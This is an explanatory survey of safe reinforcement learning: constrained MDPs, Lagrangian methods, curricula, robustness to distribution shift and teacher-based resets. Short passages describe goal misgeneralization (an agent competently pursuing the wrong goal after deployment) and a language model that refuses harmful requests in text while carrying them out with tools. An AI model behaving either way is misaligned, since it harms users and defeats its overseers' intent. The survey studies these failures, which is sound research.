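# Curriculum learning and the robustness of safe reinforcement learning under distribution shift

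## Constraints, staged training and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions, and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost below a limit. Curriculum learning starts the agent on easy versions of a task and moves it on to harder ones. Researchers combine the two mostly because an agent that starts on the hardest version tends to fail often and learn little from its failures. An agent that learned to be safe in this way may not stay safe when conditions change.

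### A robot among hazards

In one task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, a small robot on a flat floor has to reach a marked goal and should avoid the circular patches, called hazards, scattered around it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, explains that the robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Every time step in which the robot does something unsafe adds 1 to its cost. The hazards have no physical substance, so the robot can drive straight through them.

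In current work, the robot's policy is a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next action, and training adjusts the network's weights. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted the paths of two policies over one episode in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with a harder version of the same task. A robot trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that ignores cost) cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A robot trained with CRPO, an algorithm that takes cost into account, went round most of the hazards and still reached 31. That episode was on the easiest level, and avoiding hazards often reduces performance by more than this.

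Subtracting a fixed penalty from the robot's reward for each hazard it touches may not make it careful. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the penalty that will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They propose that the designer set the acceptable amount of cost and let the algorithm set the penalty.

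The mathematical form of this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of the possible states and actions, the transition dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function R, a cost function C, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a cost limit d. In the notation of Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

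maximise E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, γ^t makes later steps count for less, and E_π is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Experiments often leave out the discount when they report results. For example, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its total undiscounted cost per episode averages less than 25. The constraint applies to the average, so single episodes may exceed the limit. The average is also specific to one environment. If the transition dynamics change, the same policy can have a different expected cost, and the constraint doesn't guarantee that this new cost stays below d.

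A standing objection to constraints is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can meet the limit and cause that harm anyway. Constraints would then only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward function. They also conjecture that "do not strike a human" should carry over between jobs better than instructions for assembling a particular widget.

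### How a Lagrangian method sets the fine

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn it back into an ordinary problem with an adjustable fine. Write J_R for the policy's expected reward and J_C for its expected cost. A Lagrangian method maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the fine per unit of cost. PPO-Lagrangian, which recurs throughout this literature, repeats four steps:

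1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program averages the reward and the cost.
2. For each action the program estimates an "advantage", meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual choice. It does this once for reward and once for cost, and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.
3. PPO changes the policy a little, so that actions with a high combined score become more likely.
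4. The program updates the weight: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01. If the robot averaged a cost of 40, λ rises to 0.65, and touching a hazard is penalized more heavily in the next round. If it averaged 15, λ falls to 0.40, and the robot has more freedom to pursue goals. With several constraints, each gets its own multiplier, as in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

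In theory, there is a value of λ for which the adjustable-fine problem has the same solution as the original one. Finding it is hard, and the update rule tends to overshoot. The rule adds up past violations, so λ can stay high after the robot has started to meet the limit, then fall until the robot starts entering the hazards again. A variant called PID control damps these swings by adding terms for the size of the present violation and how fast the cost is growing. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see the world through a camera, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit but fluctuated around it, often with the lowest reward of all the methods. The PID version met the limit consistently and usually performed better.

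That ranking may not hold on other tasks or at other cost limits. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and plotted reward against cost. The slope of the curve, which is the reward an agent gives up for each unit of cost it avoids, varied between tasks and along the curve within a single task. A limit of 25 can therefore reduce reward a lot on one task and very little on another. They also compared the plain and PID updates at different limits, and neither was always best. Results at a single cost limit, which many papers report, therefore deserve some caution.

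Constraints can also reduce reward. Across the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended with less than 3% of plain PPO's excess cost, but with 24% of its reward. Another method, constrained policy optimisation, kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess cost.

### What a curriculum consists of

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe a curriculum as a way of sorting the experience an agent acquires so that it learns faster or better. Their example is Quick Chess, which introduces children to chess with pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, then further pieces and larger boards. They formally define a curriculum as a graph whose nodes are sets of training samples and whose arrows show the order of the sets, so one task can build on several others. In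 practice, most curricula are a single sequence of tasks. For the robot, that might mean an empty floor, then a few hazards, then many.

Whoever designs one has to decide what counts as difficult, in what order the tasks come, and when the agent moves on.

A designer can judge a task's difficulty from the task itself, for instance by counting hazards, or from the learner, by measuring how often the robot fails. The two need not agree. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) compared measures of both kinds on a collection of English sentence pairs and found them largely independent, although researchers have reported successful curricula with each. In safe reinforcement learning, a task can also be hard for reward but easy for cost, such as reaching a distant goal on an empty floor. Ready-made difficulty levels mix the two. In CRAX, the goal task has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through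 at level 1, eight such hazards and eight solid obstacles at level 2, and 12 hazards and eight obstacles at level 3, while the goals shrink.

The phrase "easy to hard" also leaves the form of the progression open, as *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026) notes. The paper defines a scheduler as a function that takes the difficulty ratings and the stage of training and returns a probability distribution over the training examples. Easy tasks may stay in the mix to the end or drop out as hard ones come in. In reinforcement learning, the order also affects the training data because, as Narvekar and colleagues explain, the samples an agent collects in a task depend on how it behaves there, and therefore on what earlier tasks taught it. For example, a robot that learned to drive at full speed on an empty floor will encounter its first hazards at that speed.

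The simplest schedules change levels after a fixed amount of training. Tomilin and colleagues split the training budget equally between their three levels, whether or not the agent had mastered one before starting the next. Other schedules wait until the agent's performance passes a threshold. Difficulty ratings can also become outdated as the agent improves, a problem still under study in the training of language models. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) describes a test of ratings fixed at the start of training and compares two schedules that re-rate the problems as the model changes. One always picks problems from a middle band of difficulty, and the other moves on to harder bands.

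Reports of a curriculum's benefit may count only the training time on the final task, or may also include the time spent on earlier tasks. Narvekar and colleagues warn that this choice changes the comparison. It also affects the measured safety cost, which should include collisions on the easy floors.

The idea dates from the early 1990s. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained networks on complex sentences with relative clauses and number agreement. Networks that started with full memory failed, while those whose working memory started small and then grew succeeded. In his earlier *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, presenting the sentences in stages also worked. "Starting small" therefore first referred to the network's memory as much as to its training data. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, focused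 on the training data. They hypothesised that easy examples speed up training and lead the network to a better local minimum. They likened this to continuation methods, which first solve a smoothed version of a problem and then gradually restore the detail. According to *Dual-Criterion Curriculum Learning* (2026), self-paced learning measures an example's difficulty by the model's own error, so the curriculum adapts as the model learns and the designer doesn't have to fix a schedule in advance.

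### Refusal as safe behaviour

For a language model, the closest equivalent to avoiding a hazard is refusing a harmful request. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes the simplest way to teach this, which is to train the model on harmful questions with refusals as the answers. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning on a score for answer quality, or with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

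Most refusal training is not a CMDP because it has no separate cost and no limit d. The weight given to safety depends instead on how many refusals the data contain or how they are scored. Researchers therefore report the harmful response rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully), the attack success rate (the share of deliberate attempts to defeat its refusals that succeed), and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). A model that refuses everything gives no harmful responses but is useless, like a robot that incurs zero cost by parking in an empty corner.

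One exception is *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which imposes a cost limit. Its multiplier rises while the language model's cost exceeds the limit and falls afterwards, as the robot's did. A looser limit made the answers more helpful and less harmless. But the cost in those tests is a score from another trained model, so the limit applies to that model's estimate rather than to counted events such as collisions.

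### What can change after training

A context is the set of parameters that defines one version of a task, such as the positions of the goal and hazards. The target distribution is the mix of contexts in which the trained policy is meant to work. Safety Gym randomizes its layouts at the start of every episode, so the robot always faces a new one. Testing on new layouts is still in-distribution if the same generator produced the training layouts. Distribution shift occurs when the test conditions come from a different distribution than the training conditions.

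Distribution shift can affect the robot in several ways. It may face new contexts, such as floors with twice as many hazards as any in training. The dynamics may change, as on a slippery floor where the same motor command carries the robot further, perhaps into a hazard it would otherwise have missed. Or the observations may become inaccurate while the environment stays the same, as when a noisy sensor reports a hazard half a metre from its true position.

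These kinds overlap in practice. Kwon and colleagues study simulated diabetes care, where each new patient is a new context and also responds differently to the same dose of insulin. They stress that the policy cannot observe this difference. A robot can sense a crowded floor and may slow down, but no reading shows a patient's insulin sensitivity, so the policy has to infer it from changes in blood glucose, if it can. Hidden changes should therefore be harder to handle.

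Language models face a different kind of shift when users make requests whose subject or disguise the refusal data did not cover. A larger shift occurs when a model that learned to refuse in chat gains tools to browse websites, run programs or send messages. The harm then comes from the model's actions, and it can refuse a request in text but still carry it out with its tools.

### Safe when?

"Is the agent safe?" runs together three questions with different answers.

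One question is whether the agent is safe while it trains. This hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, but OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot that starts training by moving at random near workers. Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps over all of training. Other researchers count only the cost above the limit and call the total constraint violation regret. The two measures can rank methods differently, and a low cost rate can hide large swings in cost, as Ray and colleagues concede.

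Another question is whether the finished policy meets its cost limit on the target distribution. A policy can do so even if it violated the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods as they trained on a task where a simulated humanoid has to keep to a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, one by more than the entire allowance on average. A curriculum might reduce violations during training without making the final policy safer, or the reverse, so experiments need to report both.

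The last question is whether the policy is still safe after a shift, which the answers to the other two don't settle. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, policies from eight algorithms met their constraints on the training patients but frequently broke safety requirements on new patients. OpenAI listed distribution shift as an open problem when it released Safety Gym in 2019, and the benchmark had no fixed split between training and test layouts. Seven years later, Kwon and colleagues wrote that most work on robustness to shift had looked at reward, and that few studies had checked whether the safety constraints held.

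## Theory: when a constraint met in training holds elsewhere

### When the mix of contexts changes

Suppose a trained robot has a cost limit of 25 per episode, and its average cost is 10 on easy floors and 60 on hard ones. If 95% of the training floors are easy, its expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.5, which is half the limit. In a building where half the floors are hard, its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35, which exceeds the limit even though the policy and its average cost on each kind of floor are the same.

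A short calculation gives the most that a change of mix can add. Write J_C(θ) for the policy's expected cost in context θ, p(θ) for that context's share of training and q(θ) for its share in use. The expected cost then changes by

Σ_θ (q(θ) − p(θ)) × J_C(θ)

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so subtracting the lowest cost, m, from every J_C(θ) leaves this sum as it was. After the subtraction, contexts that became rarer contribute zero or less. Contexts that became more common contribute at most M − m for each unit of share they gained, where M is the highest cost. The total share gained is the total variation distance between the two mixes, TV(p, q), which equals half the sum of the absolute differences |q(θ) − p(θ)|. Therefore

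change in expected cost ≤ (M − m) × TV(p, q)

For the robot, the range of costs is 60 − 10 = 50 and the share of hard floors rose by 0.45, so the bound is 22.5, exactly the rise from 12.5 to 35. With only two contexts, the bound is exact whenever the higher-cost one becomes more common, but with many contexts it's usually loose. The robot's cost started 12.5 below its limit, so by this bound it stays within the limit as long as the total variation distance is at most 12.5/50 = 0.25, which means up to 30% hard floors.

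M is hard to set in practice because a policy's cost on a kind of floor is unknown until someone tries it there. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step can add 1 to the cost, the only certain value for M is 1,000, and the guarantee then covers a shift of little more than 1%. Rare contexts are a problem even when they occur in training, because a batch of 100 episodes contains only about five hard floors, too few to estimate the cost well. The bound also does not cover changes in the dynamics, such as slippery floors, which alter J_C(θ) itself.

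Two policies can also have the same average cost in training but very different costs elsewhere. A second robot might incur a cost of 12 on easy floors and 22 on hard ones. Its expected cost in training is also 12.5, but in the building with half hard floors it is only 17. If the two robots earn the same reward in training, they are equally good solutions to the CMDP. The second robot is safe under every mix of these floors because its cost stays below 25 on each kind, though the constraint did not require this.

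### What the order of training can add

If the last stage of a curriculum uses the target distribution and the intended cost limit, the earlier stages can change how the agent reaches the best policy, but not which policy that is.

For a small CMDP with known dynamics, a solver finds the optimum from any starting point, because the problem can be written as a linear programme. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) sets out this standard exact method. The unknown is the occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and the equations that tie the shares to the dynamics are also linear.

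Deep reinforcement learning instead adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and where it ends up can depend on where it starts. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give an example with three states, two actions and two possible sets of dynamics, where the aim is to keep the worse of two expected costs low. Always taking one action gives a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the other gives 0.505. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps stays close to it. This happens because of the problem itself, since the example doesn't use a network.

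Such traps don't occur when there is only one set of dynamics, the policy is a table of action probabilities, and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The last condition often fails in practice. For example, a robot that always starts at the door has to find the far rooms before it can learn anything about them.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats either an apple or a banana, only one of which is correct. An agent trained directly on the target distribution levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, while always choosing the better fruit would return 3.0. Another agent, trained on a curriculum that gradually increased the number of rooms but kept the true odds for the fruit,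 learned to solve levels with more rooms. Both agents had the same final task and the same odds, so the benefit came from the order of the training levels.

The path also matters when several policies are equally good by the training objective, like the two robots with a training cost of 12.5. Chance and initialisation typically decide which optimal policy an algorithm reaches, according to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). A curriculum might make training more likely to produce the robot with a cost of 22 on hard floors than the one with a cost of 60, for example by including practice on hard floors. But CMDP theory doesn't imply that it will, so this needs to be tested experimentally.

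### How a curriculum can mislead about hidden conditions

A curriculum deliberately trains the agent on a mix of contexts that differs from the target distribution. When part of the context is hidden from the agent, this mismatch can itself cause harm, a problem Jiang and colleagues call curriculum-induced covariate shift. In their example, a self-driving car can't detect in advance the black ice that occasionally forms on roads. If the car trains often on icy roads because they are hard, it learns to expect ice and drives slowly in fair weather.

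The best action under uncertainty depends on how probable each hidden condition is, given what the agent has observed. By Bayes's rule, that probability is proportional to how common the condition is multiplied by how well it fits the observations. The agent learns how common each condition is from training, so a curriculum can bias its estimate. This bias does no harm if the observations identify the condition and training includes every condition that can occur. It is therefore safe to use a curriculum for a goal position that the robot can see, but it may not be safe for a patient's insulin sensitivity in the diabetes simulations of Kwon and colleagues.

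In the fruit task, the apple is correct in 70% of episodes and gives a reward of 3 when correct, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and gives 10. Always choosing the banana is therefore better, averaging 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 against 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple. If a curriculum happens to present levels in which the apple is correct 80% of the time, the apple averages 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0. The agent learns to choose the apple, and on the target distribution it averages 2.1 instead of 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice in training once it is correct in more than 10/13 of episodes, or about 77%, so a bias of about 7 percentage points is enough to cause the error.

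In this task the remedy is simple. The curriculum controls only the number of rooms, and the program draws the correct fruit at its true odds each time. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works because the fruit affects only the final reward. Ice affects the whole drive, and a car that meets ice only at its true, low rate gets little practice on it. For such cases they propose SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay), which works as follows:

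1. The curriculum picks a context, such as a track with a lot of ice, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, the program calculates how probable each hidden condition is, using the true odds and everything the car has observed so far.
3. It draws a hidden condition from those probabilities and sets up a second simulator, with the car in the same place but the ice redrawn. It then applies the car's chosen action there.
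4. The car learns from the reward and the next state in the second simulator.

The curriculum controls which situations the car encounters, but the car learns what is likely to happen in them from the true probabilities. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for this objective is also optimal under the true distribution in every situation the training covers.

The SAMPLR experiments used a racing game in which, on average, about 6% of the track was icy during training. The test tracks were unfamiliar Formula 1 circuits. With ice at the training rate, SAMPLR earned an average return of 616, naive grounding 618 and the uncorrected curriculum 543. The advantage of practising on ice appeared only out of distribution. With 40% ice, SAMPLR earned 195, naive grounding 75 and the uncorrected curriculum 43. These figures measure reward, and there was no separate cost for leaving the road.

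The uncorrected curriculum trained the cars on less ice than random sampling did. It chose contexts by estimated regret, which is how far the agent's return fell below the best policy's. Clear tracks allow higher returns, so regret could be larger on them. A curriculum that selects contexts by a formula for difficulty may therefore avoid the dangerous ones, so it's worth checking which contexts it selected.

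SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, and it needs the true probabilities of the hidden conditions. Such simulators are common, but the probabilities are often harder to get. Training without a curriculum doesn't remove this second problem, because randomising over many simulated environments also requires arbitrary assumptions about their distribution, as Jiang (2023) points out in his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*.

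The same bias should affect cost, although Jiang and colleagues don't study this. If half the floors in the last stage are difficult but only 5% of the floors the robot meets in use are, a Lagrangian method raises its multiplier too far, and the robot gives up reward for caution it doesn't need. If the last stage is too easy, the multiplier stays too low, and the robot exceeds its cost limit in use.

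### The mouse and the cheese

Besides having the wrong expectations, an agent can learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" does nearly as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese". If the cheese is usually elsewhere after deployment, the first mouse still runs skilfully to the corner but usually finds nothing there, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

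In most training mazes, every policy that is best for reaching the corner is also best for reaching the cheese, so the mouse has no reason to drop the wrong goal. A maze is a revealing context if some policy that is best for reaching the corner falls short of the best cheese-seeking policy by more than a constant C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of revealing contexts in training and β for their share in use, and they scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Because training is never perfect, they study how a policy within a tolerance ε of the best can go wrong.

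For ordinary training, which maximises average reward, they prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best training average pursues the wrong goal in use and loses more than βC there. Suppose 1% of training mazes (α) and 90% of mazes in use (β) are revealing, C is 0.8 and the tolerance ε is 0.02. Then a policy can be near-optimal in training and still lose more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in use, out of a possible 1.

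The proof constructs the policy. In every revealing maze, the mouse follows a corner-seeking policy that loses more than 0.8. In every other maze, it follows any policy that is best for the corner, and any such policy is also best for the cheese. In training, only 1% of mazes are revealing and the mouse loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In use, 90% of mazes are revealing, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each.

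This shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The policy loses more than 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 in training, so training to a tolerance of 0.005 would rule it out. The danger arises when revealing contexts are rare compared with the error that remains after training.

The other theorem concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. A second program, the adversary, picks the mix of mazes on which the mouse's policy has the highest expected regret. Training then minimizes this worst-case regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. According to the theorem, any policy within ε of the best by this objective is also within ε of the best average reward in use, whatever the shift. In the example, the loss in average reward is at most 0.02.

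The proof has two steps. First, the adversary could have picked the mix of mazes that the mouse meets in deployment, so the mouse's regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret. Second, the mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in deployment.

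The contrast between 0.72 and 0.02 slightly exaggerates the disadvantage of ordinary training, since the same tolerance is much harder to meet in the worst case than on average. Ordinary training would need a tolerance of 0.0002 to keep the average loss in the revealing 1% of mazes below 0.02. Reaching that precision still takes effort with the minimax objective, but the objective directs training towards the mazes where precision is lacking. In grid-world tests, current methods managed this often but not always.

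The result depends on several assumptions, including that the policy sees the context. If it can't, the lowest possible worst-case regret may be well above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with T-shaped mazes in which nothing indicates which arm holds the goal. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the best policy is to guess, with a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so a policy that fails in all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there. If it guesses in the T-mazes, it still counts as optimal by the minimax criterion. Meanwhile, the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, where the policy has nothing left to learn.

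Beukman and colleagues propose holding the policy's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the T-mazes, minimising the worst-case regret over the remaining mazes, and repeating until none are left. They prove that no round increases the worst-case regret over the remaining mazes.

Training must also be able to include situations that reveal which goal the agent has learned. For example, an adversary can't move the cheese if the simulator always puts it in the corner. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves an extreme case, in which two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Training may then produce a fully capable agent that pursues the wrong goal as soon as the two require different behavior. Choosing better among the same training situations can't prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such cases need other assumptions,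 and they point to work on agents that ask an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

Finally, the reward must be correct in the revealing contexts. These contexts are rare and odd by definition, so a designer is most likely to have made a mistake there. An adversary that concentrates on them could then reinforce the mistake.

Both theorems are about reward, and they don't carry over directly to cost limits. A robot that drives through every hazard on the shortest route to its goal can have zero regret. Measuring regret against the best policy that stays within the limit wouldn't solve this, because a policy that exceeds the limit can earn more reward and so have negative regret. A guarantee about cost has to apply the constraint to the worst-case cost.

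### Keeping to the limit in the worst case

The robust constrained Markov decision process does this for changes in the dynamics. The designer specifies a set U of possible dynamics, for example every degree of slipperiness up to some maximum, and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise min_{P∈U} J_R(π, P)  subject to  max_{P∈U} J_C(π, P) ≤ d

J_R(π, P) and J_C(π, P) are the expected reward and cost of policy π under the dynamics P. If a policy satisfies the constraint for every P in the set U, its expected cost stays within the limit when the real dynamics are in U or are any mix of dynamics from U. The constraint guarantees nothing for dynamics outside U. A larger set, or robustness budget, covers more dynamics but usually lowers reward, and some curricula enlarge the set in stages.

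*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small grid that has two routes to a target. The short route passes close to penalised blocks, and the long one avoids them. When every move succeeds, the short route is safe and efficient. When the agent sometimes slips, only the long route satisfies the constraint, so a robust policy takes it even if the agent never slipped in training.

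Such a problem is hard to solve. Lagrangian methods rely on strong duality, meaning that the best reward attainable under the constraint equals the value of the problem with an adjustable penalty at the best choice of λ. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary CMDPs have this property under mild conditions because reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure.

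Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. In an ordinary CMDP, the upper edge of this cloud of points has no dents, because any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Choosing the best policy for a given λ is like lowering a line of slope λ until it touches the cloud. With no dents, some slope makes the line touch the edge at the cost limit. If there is a dent at the limit, the sides of the dent stop the line before it reaches the policy at the bottom, whatever the slope.

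Robustness can introduce non-convexity because the worst dynamics for reward may differ from the worst dynamics for cost, and both may change with the policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual proof fails here because it combines reward and penalty into one sum under a single set of dynamics, and the robust problem has no such single set. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) shows that, even for a fixed penalty weight λ, the standard method for unconstrained robust problems no longer applies.

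Ma and colleagues found a concrete case with two states, which can be thought of as work and a safety check. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at work, and the constraint requires a minimum discounted amount of time in checks. At work, the agent can carry on or request a check, and a request succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After a check, it returns to work. The worst case for the reward is that requests succeed often, since checks take time away from work, while the worst case for the constraint is that they succeed rarely. The robust problem uses each worst case separately, even though no real machine behaves in both ways.

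With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that never requests a check earns 2 and gets no check time. One that always requests checks earns about 1.45 in the worst case and gets about 0.22 of check time. Ma and colleagues evaluate their formulas at a requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, but the formulas also give a gap at a feasible requirement such as 0.1. The best policy then requests a check about 42% of the time and earns 1.727, while the adjustable-fine problem has a value of 1.755, which no single policy of this kind attains. This gap is small, but it may have a large effect on training, because for every λ the best response is either never to request a check or always to do so. A method that fully optimised the policy for each λ would jump from no checks to more than twice the required amount as λ passed 2.45, and would never settle on 42%.

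Tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between the two extremes would attain 1.755 and meet the requirement on average. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that letting agents randomise over whole policies in this way restores strong duality. This is a poor choice for safety because the agent would do no checks in 55% of episodes.

A gap doesn't mean that a Lagrangian method must fail on a given problem, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and the absence of a gap doesn't guarantee success. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues constructed a problem with two possible sets of dynamics in which the gradients for the objective and the constraint cancel out at a bad policy, so training stops there even with the right λ. They also ran experiments on small random problems with five constraints, and in one of the two robust settings, a Lagrangian method found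 no policy that met the constraints.

At each step, their alternative improves whichever quantity, the objective or one of the constraints, is furthest from its target, which avoids adding the gradients. It met the constraints in every setting they tried. They also claimed to prove that it always finds a near-optimal policy, but withdrew that result because of an error in the proof. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues then showed that even solving the problem approximately is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do so efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. This holds even when the dynamics can vary independently for each state and action, which is usually the easy case.

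Ma and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a method that switches between improving the reward and repairing violated constraints. It comes close to the best policy, up to an error that grows with the size of U. The guarantee therefore weakens as the dynamics can change more, which is when robustness matters most. An earlier version of the paper left out this error, and they added it after a reader's comment exposed the mistake.

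These results leave open whether a curriculum over the robustness budget would help. Such a curriculum starts with a small set of dynamics and enlarges it, so training begins the hardest stage from a different policy. In problems with bad local optima, that policy could be closer to a good solution or to a bad optimum.

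## Algorithm experiments: staging help, tasks and cost limits to reduce violations in training

Theory doesn't establish whether training order makes an agent safer, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Researchers have made staged changes to the help an agent gets near danger, the tasks it trains on and the cost limit it has to meet. Most of these researchers aim to reduce violations during training, which matters if a robot has to learn in the real world, and then test the finished policy on the target distribution.

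### Counting violations without letting them cancel

Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a robot's policy has an expected cost of 45 in one episode and, after an update, 5 in the next. The average is exactly 25, although the robot spent half its training on a policy that broke the limit. Constraint violation regret counts only the excess. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

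Σ_l max(0, J_C(π_l, ϱ_l) − d)

where π_l is the policy in episode l, ϱ_l is the mix of contexts from which the curriculum draws at that point, and J_C is the policy's expected cost on that mix. The robot's regret is therefore 20 + 0 = 20. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for such a measure in uses like automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm and later caution can't make up for them.

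Because ϱ_l is the curriculum's own mix of tasks, a curriculum can lower the regret just by choosing harmless ones. This makes the robot safer while it trains on those tasks, but the policy may still be dangerous on the target distribution. Some experiments count failures instead, and others report the cost rate, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Help: a teacher that resets the agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) starts from how people teach a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then by running alongside ready to catch the child, and finally with knee and elbow pads. In the paper's method, CISR, a program called the teacher supervises a reinforcement learning agent called the student. The teacher has a fixed list of interventions, each consisting of a set of trigger states and a rule for where to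 put the student when it enters one of those states.

The student earns no reward for a reset, and a constraint limits its average number of resets per episode. Otherwise it could learn to rely on resets that won't be available after training. The student improves its policy with PPO, using multipliers that penalise it for breaking the constraints.

An intervention prevents every failure in training if it triggers in all dangerous states and the student can't reach a dangerous state in one action from a state where it doesn't trigger. On a frozen lake, for example, an agent that moves one tile at a time must be next to a hole before it can fall in, and the teacher catches it there. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that after training, without the teacher, the student can fail only in episodes where it would have needed a reset or where the teacher would have been too late. So if a policy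 needs at most 0.1 resets per episode and never fails under supervision, it fails in at most 10% of episodes on its own.

Any intervention that blocks every route to danger keeps the student safe for as long as the teacher uses it. Among such interventions, the order can't make training any safer, but it can change how well the student learns. The teacher's problem is therefore to find the sequence after which the student earns the most reward. It solves this by training one student after another:

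1. The teacher takes an untrained student and a switching rule, which lists the interventions in order and gives two thresholds for each switch. The teacher moves on when the student's average return is above one threshold and its rate of excess resets is below the other.
2. The student trains under this rule.
3. The finished student acts in the original environment without help, and the teacher records its return.
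4. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, proposes the next rule to try.

A rule with two switches has only seven parameters (three interventions and four thresholds), so the search can be short. On the frozen lake, the teacher tried 10 random rules and then 20 that the optimiser proposed, testing each on one student.

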